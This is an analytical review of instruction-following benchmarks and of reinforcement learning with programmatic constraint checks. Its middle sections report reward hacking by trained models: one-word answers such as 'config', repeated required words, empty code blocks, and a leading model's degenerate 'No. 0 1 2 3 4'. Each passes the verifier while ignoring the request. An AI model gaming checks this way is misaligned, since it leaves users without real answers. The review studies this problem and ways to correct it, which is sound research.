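Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a third piece of evidence in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They trained one copy of each of two models on data from IFEval and another on data from IFBench's training set. Training on IFEval data raised IFBench scores by 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B (from 26.5% to 32.0%) and by 13.9 for Llama-3.1-8B (from 22.5% to 36.4%), so learning IFEval's types did carry over to other constraints. The copies trained on IFBench's training set reached 34.9% and 34.4%, so the wider range of types gave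 no consistent advantage.

A better experiment would make every constraint type familiar to one model and new to another. Researchers could pool the types from IFEval, IFTrain and IFBench, leave out the 11 fixed tasks, and divide the rest at random into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together. They would train one copy of a model on each half and test both copies on all the types, using fresh requests. If the copies averaged 80% on familiar types and 70% on new ones, unfamiliarity would account for the ten-point gap. Any difference in scores between familiar IFEval types and familiar IFBench types would come from difficulty. The starting model should not have been trained on any of these types, which rules out many published models.

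### Turning the checks into a reward

Pyatkin and colleagues used the verifiers for training as well as testing. They took requests from a public training set and added constraints from IFTrain and IFEval, making about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts for most experiments. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and learned from their rewards, as VRPCoder did with its programs. The reward for an answer is a sum over its constraints:

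reward = Σ (constraint satisfied: 1 or 0) × multiplier × weight

If every multiplier and weight is 1, an answer that satisfies three of four constraints gets a reward of 3. Zhang and colleagues object that two answers can get the same total while breaking different constraints, so the reward doesn't show which ones an answer broke. One alternative is to reward only answers that satisfy every constraint, but a weak model may rarely produce one. In the group's tests on three small models, IFBench scores were 0.5 to 2.8 points higher with partial credit than with this all-or-nothing reward.

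Their own method makes more use of failed answers by deleting the broken constraints from the prompt, so that each answer becomes a correct response to an easier prompt. It then trains on both versions. This added another 3.6 to 4.2 points to the IFBench scores.

To avoid impossible prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues have the generator check a dictionary of contradictory constraints, such as all capitals and all lower case, before combining any. A dictionary that lists only constraint types would miss conflicts that depend on the details, such as a limit of 20 words with a minimum of 30 sentences, or a ban on a word that the request needs.

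### The training experiments

Most of the experiments start from Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model already trained on example answers and on people's preferences between answers.

The researchers varied the maximum number of constraints in a training prompt from one to six. Higher maximums generally produced better results on both benchmarks, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Practice with combinations may therefore help even on simpler prompts. But a prompt with six constraints also gives the model more practice on individual types than a prompt with one, so a fair comparison would keep the total number of constraints equal.

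**Number of familiar types.** In the next experiment, all the models trained on IFTrain's 29 constraint types, plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, as one would expect, while IFBench scores changed less. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that a greater variety of types helps models generalise, but this experiment supports that only weakly.

The experiment on parameter ranges kept the constraint types the same but changed the numbers in them. For example, a limit on the number of sentences took values from 1 to 20 in the test. Training used the same range, a wider range that included it, or a different range, from 20 to 40. The different range consistently gave the lowest IFEval scores, and the wider range did as well as the same range or better. This fits the routing result in which training on varied vehicle capacities made solvers much more reliable.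 The low scores may also have a simpler explanation. Many answers have fewer than 20 sentences anyway, so a limit between 20 and 40 often has no effect and teaches the model little.

The researchers also left out one category of IFEval's constraint types from training at a time. Removing the length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Removing the constraints on capital letters or on format hardly mattered, and the score stayed around 89.7%. These small effects may not show generalisation to held-out types, because the starting model already followed 94.2% of format constraints and 82.9% of those on capital letters. It was weaker on keywords (79.3%) and length (68.6%), so it had more room to improve with training on them. The score on the removed category alone would be a more direct test, because the score for the whole benchmark dilutes the effect of one missing category.

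Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of good and bad answers. With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, which tests new constraint types, reinforcement learning had only a small advantage, scoring 30.6% to DPO's 29.3%.

The reinforcement learning run in that comparison came within three points of their best Tülu model on IFEval but was 14 points behind it on IFBench. One possible reason is that the comparison used only prompts that at least one of five existing models had answered fully correctly. This would have removed many of the hardest prompts, which may be the most useful for learning to follow new constraints.

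Models that started without instruction training and learned to reason before answering scored higher on IFBench. Llama 3.1 reached 54.1% this way, compared with 44.6% for the Tülu model built on Llama 3.1. These models could also write up to 10,240 tokens, five times the usual limit in the other experiments, so the reasoning may explain the improvement better than the starting point does.

### The gains and what they cost

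The paper's introduction reports that training raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench, but its results tables give the final IFBench score as 44.6%. The introduction's starting scores are for the finished Tülu 3 model, which had gone through a separate round of reinforcement learning. The training run started from the DPO version, so the next table uses that version's scores.

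| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of general answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The gains are 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench when measured from the right starting point, slightly larger than they appear in the introduction. Performance in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed little, but the quality of general answers fell sharply.

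The model had learned to prioritise the constraints over the request. In one example, the trained model had to find the most profitable price for a shop's flowers and include certain unrelated words in its answer. It just repeated those words over and over.

To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scored the general quality of each answer. If an answer satisfied at least some constraints, its reward rose by 1 when its quality score was above a threshold and fell by 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to about 30%, so most of the gain on new constraint types disappeared.

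### Following the rules without answering the question

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training on five set-ups with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each answer dealt with the request, ignoring the constraint, and this rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. One prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The trained model replied with only the word "config", and the verifier accepted it.

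A model can pass constraint types it has never seen just by writing shorter answers, which can look like generalisation. A one-word answer satisfies many word-level rules, such as those against repeated words or against neighbouring words with the same first letter. Yoon and colleagues found that word-level constraints brought the largest gains in following rules, the largest losses in quality and much shorter answers. The Tülu model of Pyatkin and colleagues also improved most on word-level constraints, from 7.0% to 48.1%.

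Yoon and colleagues propose a reward that discourages such answers without a separate judge. It uses the original model, before training, in three steps:

1. The original model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. It then calculates how likely each answer's wording would be if the prompt had contained only the request. These two values become a lower and an upper limit.
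3. During training, an answer that satisfies at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its likelihood is between the limits. An answer above the upper limit earns nothing, because repetitive text can be very likely without being useful.

With this reward, quality stayed at 4.6 and the average IFBench score rose to 34.6%, a gain of 7.7 points instead of 18.0. Much of the original gain seems to have come from giving worse answers, though another method might keep more of it. On three benchmarks that use written grading criteria, the new reward improved 40 of 45 results, while the ordinary reward improved only 14.

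Leading models can have the same problem. When Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an answer with exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," although it answered the same request very well without the constraint. Across the leading models they tested, higher IFBench scores tended to go with lower quality. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word, and a model that ignores such a rule can give a better recipe. But DeepSeek's poor answer was avoidable, because a full answer could easily include exactly five numbers.

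### IFBench in late 2026

IFBench lost much of its difficulty for leading models far sooner than its designers' first results suggested. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 ranked first with 83.3% on the *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

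Artificial Analysis had already dropped IFBench from its overall index of model ability in June, citing "saturation" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that an earlier revision of the index replaced three saturated benchmarks but kept IFBench.

This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on IFBench's own constraint types. Models have become better at reasoning, and reinforcement learning with verifiers has spread, so scores would probably have risen anyway. But the 58 types and their verifiers are public, so the types are no longer guaranteed to be new to a model.

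### MOSAIC and LIFT-Bench

Newer benchmarks mostly address other weaknesses. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a set of 4,000 generated prompts with up to 20 constraints each. It lets researchers compare results by the type and number of constraints (see the next section). Its generator is public, so researchers can replace leaked prompts with new ones. But its constraints cover only format, style and structure, so like IFBench it does not check whether an answer has the right content.

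Goldstein and colleagues address this with LIFT-Bench, their own benchmark of 784 tasks. In most of them, a model writes a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the event began. Applying constraints to separate sections also allows more combinations, since one section can be in German and the next in French.

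A program checks the German and the word count, while a language model judges the content. Content requirements count towards the score, so an answer that only follows the formatting rules does badly. But the judge makes mistakes, and its agreement with human graders had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

The benchmark also includes "flat" tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole answer, as in IFBench. This table shows average scores, with partial credit for satisfying some of the constraints.

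| Model | Constraints on separate sections | Constraints on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models did worse on the flat tasks, even though these have far fewer constraints in total. GPT-5 nano did better on them. The number of constraints is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless we also know how much of the answer each constraint covers.

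LIFT-Bench does not hold out constraint types. The same generator produces both the benchmark and its training set, LIFT-Train, so a model trained on LIFT-Train is tested on familiar types. Goldstein and colleagues compared LIFT-Train with IFTrain by training Qwen2.5-7B on each. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, the last two tests in the table, are outside benchmarks that also judge content.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
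|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Training on IFTrain again shortened the median answer from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with longer training. LIFT-Train avoided this problem, but its large gain on LIFT-Bench hardly carried over to the other tests. The model improved by 39.9 points on the constraint types it was trained on and by only 0.8 points on IFBench.

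## Constraint Saturation Evaluation: raising the number of constraints from one to twelve

Prompts in IFEval and IFBench have too few constraints to show what happens as the number of constraints grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures this with Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), a benchmark of 4,527 prompts with one to twelve constraints each. The constraints come from 36 types, each with a program that checks it. The paper compares 15 models on the benchmark.

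### COLLIE, FollowBench and ManyIFEval

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a small grammar for building text constraints from counts and positions. One example asks for a ten-word sentence whose third, seventh and tenth words are "soft", "beach" and "math". A program takes these values from passages in Wikipedia, news articles and books that fit the pattern, so every task has at least one natural solution. The first dataset has 2,080 tasks, and GPT-4 solved 50.9% on average. But each task follows one of 13 fixed patterns, so the results don't show the effect of adding one more constraint.

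*FollowBench* (2023) adds constraints one at a time, from one to five, to the same starting instruction. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or examples to imitate. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), almost all of the 13 models tested did worse with five constraints than with one.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) points out two weaknesses in FollowBench. Its mixed-constraint set has only 17 samples per level, and it uses a language model as judge, so models sometimes score higher with more constraints. The paper's own benchmark, ManyIFEval, adds one to ten of IFEval's constraints to each of 216 requests. With ten constraints, 21.3% of answers satisfied all of them when checked by programs, while GPT-4o as judge accepted 65.7%. CSE avoids this problem by checking answers only with programs.

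### How CSE builds its prompts

For each number of constraints, a generator picks a set of constraint types, fills in their values, and checks that they are compatible. It then shuffles their order and adds a topic, such as renewable energy. The constraints range from avoiding a letter to solving a logic puzzle and giving the answer as structured data.

For sets of up to five constraints, the generator lists every possible set (376,992 for five), shuffles the list and works through it. For larger sets, the list would take up too much memory, so the generator draws sets at random and uses no set more than ten times.

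Constraint values come from the same ranges whether a prompt has one constraint or twelve. An exact word count, for example, is always between 40 and 60. Prompts with more constraints therefore don't have stricter values, although a 50-word text has less room for twelve requirements than for two.

### The compatibility check and its bias

Suppose the generator draws constraints that require exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each. Six such sentences would take at least 60 words, so it rejects the set and draws again. It also rejects pairs of constraints that can never both be met, such as sentences that grow steadily longer and sentences that alternate between short and long.

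| Constraints | Possible sets | Share rejected | Sets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58,905 | 32% | 40,000 |
| 6 | 1.9 million | 61% | 751,000 |
| 8 | 30 million | 82% | 5.3 million |
| 10 | 254 million | 94% | 16 million |
| 12 | 1.25 billion | 98% | 24 million |

Many valid sets of twelve constraints remain, but constraints with few conflicts appear in them more often. For example, one constraint is an ordering puzzle whose answer must be a numbered list. The generator never combines it with four of the other 35 constraints, including a ban on digits. A random set of four constraints that includes the puzzle has a 69% chance of containing none that conflict with it, but for a random set of twelve the chance is only 20%. The puzzle therefore appears less often in long prompts than a constraint with no conflicts.

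The check also seems to miss some conflicts. The paper describes 444 prompts as deliberately impossible, but its stated design of 19 types on three topics each accounts for only 57. The other 387, nearly 9% of the 4,470 prompts the generator had accepted, are presumably ordinary prompts that turned out to be impossible. The published list of forbidden pairs omits at least one clear contradiction, between the ban on digits and a rule that the text must state its own word count as a numeral. About one in ten random sets of twelve constraints would contain both.

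Vasileva leaves the 444 prompts out of the main results. But if other impossible prompts remain, they count as failures and make long prompts look harder than they are. COLLIE avoids this problem because each of its tasks starts from a text that already satisfies the constraints.

### Two scores and their curves

CSE reports two scores for each number of constraints, k:

per-constraint success = constraints satisfied ÷ constraints imposed

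joint success = prompts with every constraint satisfied ÷ all prompts

With one constraint, the two are the same. Averaged over the 15 models, they follow these curves:

per-constraint success ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

joint success ≈ e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

Each added constraint lowers per-constraint success by about 8% and joint success by about 31%, in relative terms. With eight constraints, models satisfy each one 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

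Vasileva fitted the curves to prompts with one to eight constraints and tested them on prompts with nine to twelve. The per-constraint curve was off by 0.2 percentage points on average. This "held-out" range tests whether a curve can predict results for prompts with more constraints, but it does not test models on combinations held out of their training, because Vasileva did not train any of the models.

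The close fit also depends on averaging across models. Ten of the 15 models did better at twelve constraints than their own curves predicted, while two Claude models did worse. Claude 4.7 Opus's curve loses only 2.3% per constraint, which would take it from 66.3% at eight constraints to about 60% at twelve, but it scored 37.2%.

Errors in the checking programs compound as the models' errors do. If each program wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers, about 22% of perfect responses to twelve constraints would fail. Vasileva's audits found and fixed several such errors, but one remains in the ordering puzzle, where the program can't parse some correctly ordered lists.

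### Results by model

The first three results columns show per-constraint success. The last shows the smallest number of constraints at which joint success falls below 50%.

| Model | 1 constraint | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Joint success, all prompts | Joint success below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 49.6% | 6 |
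| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 39.4% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 7.2% | 1 |

Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six constraints, but this describes only the best two models. For 12 of the 15 models, joint success was already below half at three or fewer constraints.

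Some of the differences between models come from the test conditions. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning before the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the required answer tags in only 47% of its responses. Without tags, the programs check the whole response, so stray reasoning can break many constraints at once.

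Success also depends on the kind of constraint. On average, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time, but they found rules on the text's structure, such as an exact word count, much harder to follow. As constraints were added, success on structural rules also fell twice as fast as success on rules about particular letters and words. In an earlier version of the study, with 30 constraints and 14 models, Vasileva found that success fell fastest on constraints on relations between items, so the order depends on the constraints and models tested.

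As with IFBench, a response can pass without being good. Vasileva found that 82% of the responses that passed the code-block rule contained empty blocks.

### Do long prompts just contain harder constraints?

The falling scores could be misleading if prompts with more constraints also happened to contain harder ones. To check, Vasileva measured how often models satisfy each constraint on its own. By this measure, the average difficulty of the constraints did not vary significantly with the number in the prompt.

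Vasileva also divided the prompts into three groups by the difficulty of their constraints. With one constraint, joint success was 94% in the easiest group and 44% in the hardest, but with nine to twelve constraints it was about 1.5% in both. The position of a constraint in the prompt made almost no difference.

These controls make it unlikely that harder constraints caused the decline. They can't fully remove the bias from the compatibility check, because a constraint that is easy alone may be hard when combined with others. Harada and colleagues give an example from a programming test with six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time with the other five. Another rule required a licence notice, and its long lines may have caused the drop.

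Kutomanov objects more generally that when constraints differ in kind, the effect of their number is confounded with the effect of which ones are in the set. His alternative test uses only one kind of rule, which is to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. On this test, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. A limit of "five or six constraints" therefore applies to CSE's mix of constraints and not to language models in general.

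### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying every constraint is roughly the product of the individual success rates. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the correlation between failures in the same response averaged 0.067, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. For 54% of pairs, the correlation was within 0.05 of zero. The strongest correlations involved constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks both an exact sentence count and an acrostic, so these two had a correlation of 0.50.

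The joint scores seem at first to contradict this. If a model passed each of eight constraints 41% of the time, independently, it would pass all eight 0.41⁸ = 0.08% of the time. The actual figure was 5.7%, about 70 times as high.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over models with different pass rates. Suppose model A passes each constraint 70% of the time and model B 12%, and that each model's failures on different constraints are independent.

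| | Each constraint | All eight constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0.70⁸ = 5.8% |
| Model B | 12% | 0.12⁸ ≈ 0% |
| Average | 41% | 2.9% |

The two models pass each constraint 41% of the time on average and all eight together 2.9% of the time, about 36 times the 0.08% we would get by raising the average to the eighth power. Almost all the joint successes come from the stronger model.

Differences in difficulty between constraints have the opposite effect. If a model always passes one constraint and never passes another, its average pass rate is 50%, which suggests a joint success rate of 25%, but the actual rate is 0%. When constraints are drawn at random, these differences can only lower joint success relative to the rate the average suggests. They could raise it only if the compatibility check tended to group easy constraints together.

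We can remove the effect of unequal models by calculating the product for each model separately and then averaging. The last column of this table uses Vasileva's fitted curve.

| Constraints | Average per-constraint success | Joint success predicted from the average | Predicted model by model | Actual joint success (curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 9.6% | 15.8% | 22.5% |
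| 8 | 40.8% | 0.08% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| 12 | 29.3% | 0.00004% | 0.004% | 1.4% |

Differences between models explain only part of the excess. At eight constraints, the model-by-model prediction is 1.5%, and actual joint success is still almost four times as high. The best model, GPT-5.5, also exceeded its own prediction at six constraints. It passed each constraint 85.8% of the time, which predicts 40% joint success, but it passed all six at least half the time.

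The way joint success falls as constraints are added is also evidence against independence. If constraints were satisfied independently, the joint success rate would equal the product of their individual rates. Because constraints become harder in longer prompts, that product should fall by a larger proportion with each added constraint, but actual joint success falls by a nearly constant proportion.

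Vasileva's own comparison also found more joint success than independence predicts. The excess shrinks from 26 percentage points with one constraint to 1 point with twelve, which the paper interprets as a gradual approach to independence. But with one constraint the predicted and actual rates should be identical, because there are no other rates to multiply by. The 26-point error suggests that the prediction used each constraint's average success rate over all prompts, including the long ones where it fails more often. With twelve constraints, the excess is small only because joint success is so rare. The actual rate is 1.4%, more than three times the 0.4% prediction implied by a 1-point excess.

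Even a weak correlation can matter when there are many constraints, since eight constraints form 28 pairs. In a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), a correlation of 0.067 between every pair would raise the average prediction for the 15 models from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

Much of the rest probably comes from responses that fail nearly every constraint at once, as when a model refuses the task or runs out of tokens before it answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed. A model that gave no usable answer half the time and otherwise passed each constraint 82% of the time would also average 41% per constraint, but it would pass all eight about 10% of the time. The mean correlation of 0.067 understates this effect because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, which reduces the influence of the few models with strongly linked failures.

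In the earlier version of the study, Vasileva found that failures were much more clearly linked when models had to select objects in images. The correlation was 0.89, apparently because a model that misreads the scene gets most of the constraints wrong.

ManyIFEval gives better evidence for near-independence. Harada and colleagues multiplied each model's success rates on the individual constraints, measured in prompts with the same number of constraints. The product differed from the joint success rate by 4 percentage points at five constraints and 2 points at ten. When they used success rates from single-constraint prompts instead, the error at ten constraints was 34 points. Failures within a response can therefore be nearly independent even though every constraint becomes harder to satisfy as more are added.

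### Correlation is not the same as interference

The correlations can't establish Vasileva's further conclusion, that constraints don't interfere with one another. Suppose a model includes a required phrase 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the prompt also bans a common letter. The ban interferes with the phrase, but among prompts with both constraints, failures on the two could still be uncorrelated. A direct test would compare success on the phrase with and without the ban, keeping the number of constraints equal.

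Constraints probably interfere with one another, because per-constraint success in CSE falls from 71% to 29% as prompts include more of them. If constraints had no effect on one another, the rate would stay level. The compatibility check may hide some of this interference by removing the worst conflicts in advance.

Other studies do report interference. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) scored the tension between instructions in prompts with up to ten instructions. Tension grew with the number of instructions and helped explain the decline in performance. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), who created MOSAIC, found that some constraints help each other and others conflict.

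### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three ways to improve the results, each on three models. The first was to tell the model to plan before writing. Planning made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same token limit, but the larger token limit did help. DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint success originally fell below half at three constraints, but in the control it stayed at or above half until five.

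In the second experiment, each model reviewed and corrected its own answer. This raised joint success by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The third gave each model five attempts per prompt and counted the prompt as solved if any attempt passed. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be:

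1 − (1 − p)⁵

With p = 20%, this is 67%. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with a predicted 51 to 54. The attempts almost always differed in wording, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. A model that always solves one prompt in five and never solves the others also averages 20%, and retries would not help it. Some prompts that fail every time could be impossible ones that the compatibility check missed.

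Longer reasoning may help more than a request to plan. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), turning on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3.5 27B raised joint success from 22.3% to 37.6%. The average response also grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, which would exceed the limit for most models in CSE.

### Newer results

No CSE results seem to be available for models released since the original study. ComplexIF, from November 2026, tests 14 models, including several from CSE, with one to three of IFBench's constraints spread over a conversation. Average joint success was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while per-constraint success stayed between 33% and 40%. Unlike in CSE, adding constraints did not make each one harder to satisfy, perhaps because there were so few.

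Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to each constraint adding another chance to fail. But if three constraints were independent, even a 40% success rate on each would give only 6.4% joint success, about half the actual rate. Differences between models again explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that the designers keep a task only if a strong model satisfies every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which favours combinations that work well together. This filter initially left mostly single-constraint tasks, so they rebalanced the sample. Unlike CSE's check, the filter guarantees that each task has a solution, but it also limits the benchmark to tasks that existing models can solve.

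LIFT-Bench tests newer models on tasks with up to 80 constraints, most of which apply to separate sections of a document. Goldstein and colleagues report that, on short documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell only from 0.95 with the fewest constraints to 0.92 with the most. Claude Fable 5's score fell from 0.92 to 0.81, and that of the much weaker GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47. These scores give partial credit, so they resemble CSE's per-constraint success. They would be much lower if missing one constraint failed the whole document.

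Goldstein and colleagues also kept the number of constraints in one section of a document fixed while adding more to other sections. Each step lowered the fixed section's score by 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. For strong models, then, constraints elsewhere in a document make a given section only slightly harder. In CSE, by contrast, all the constraints apply to the same short text.
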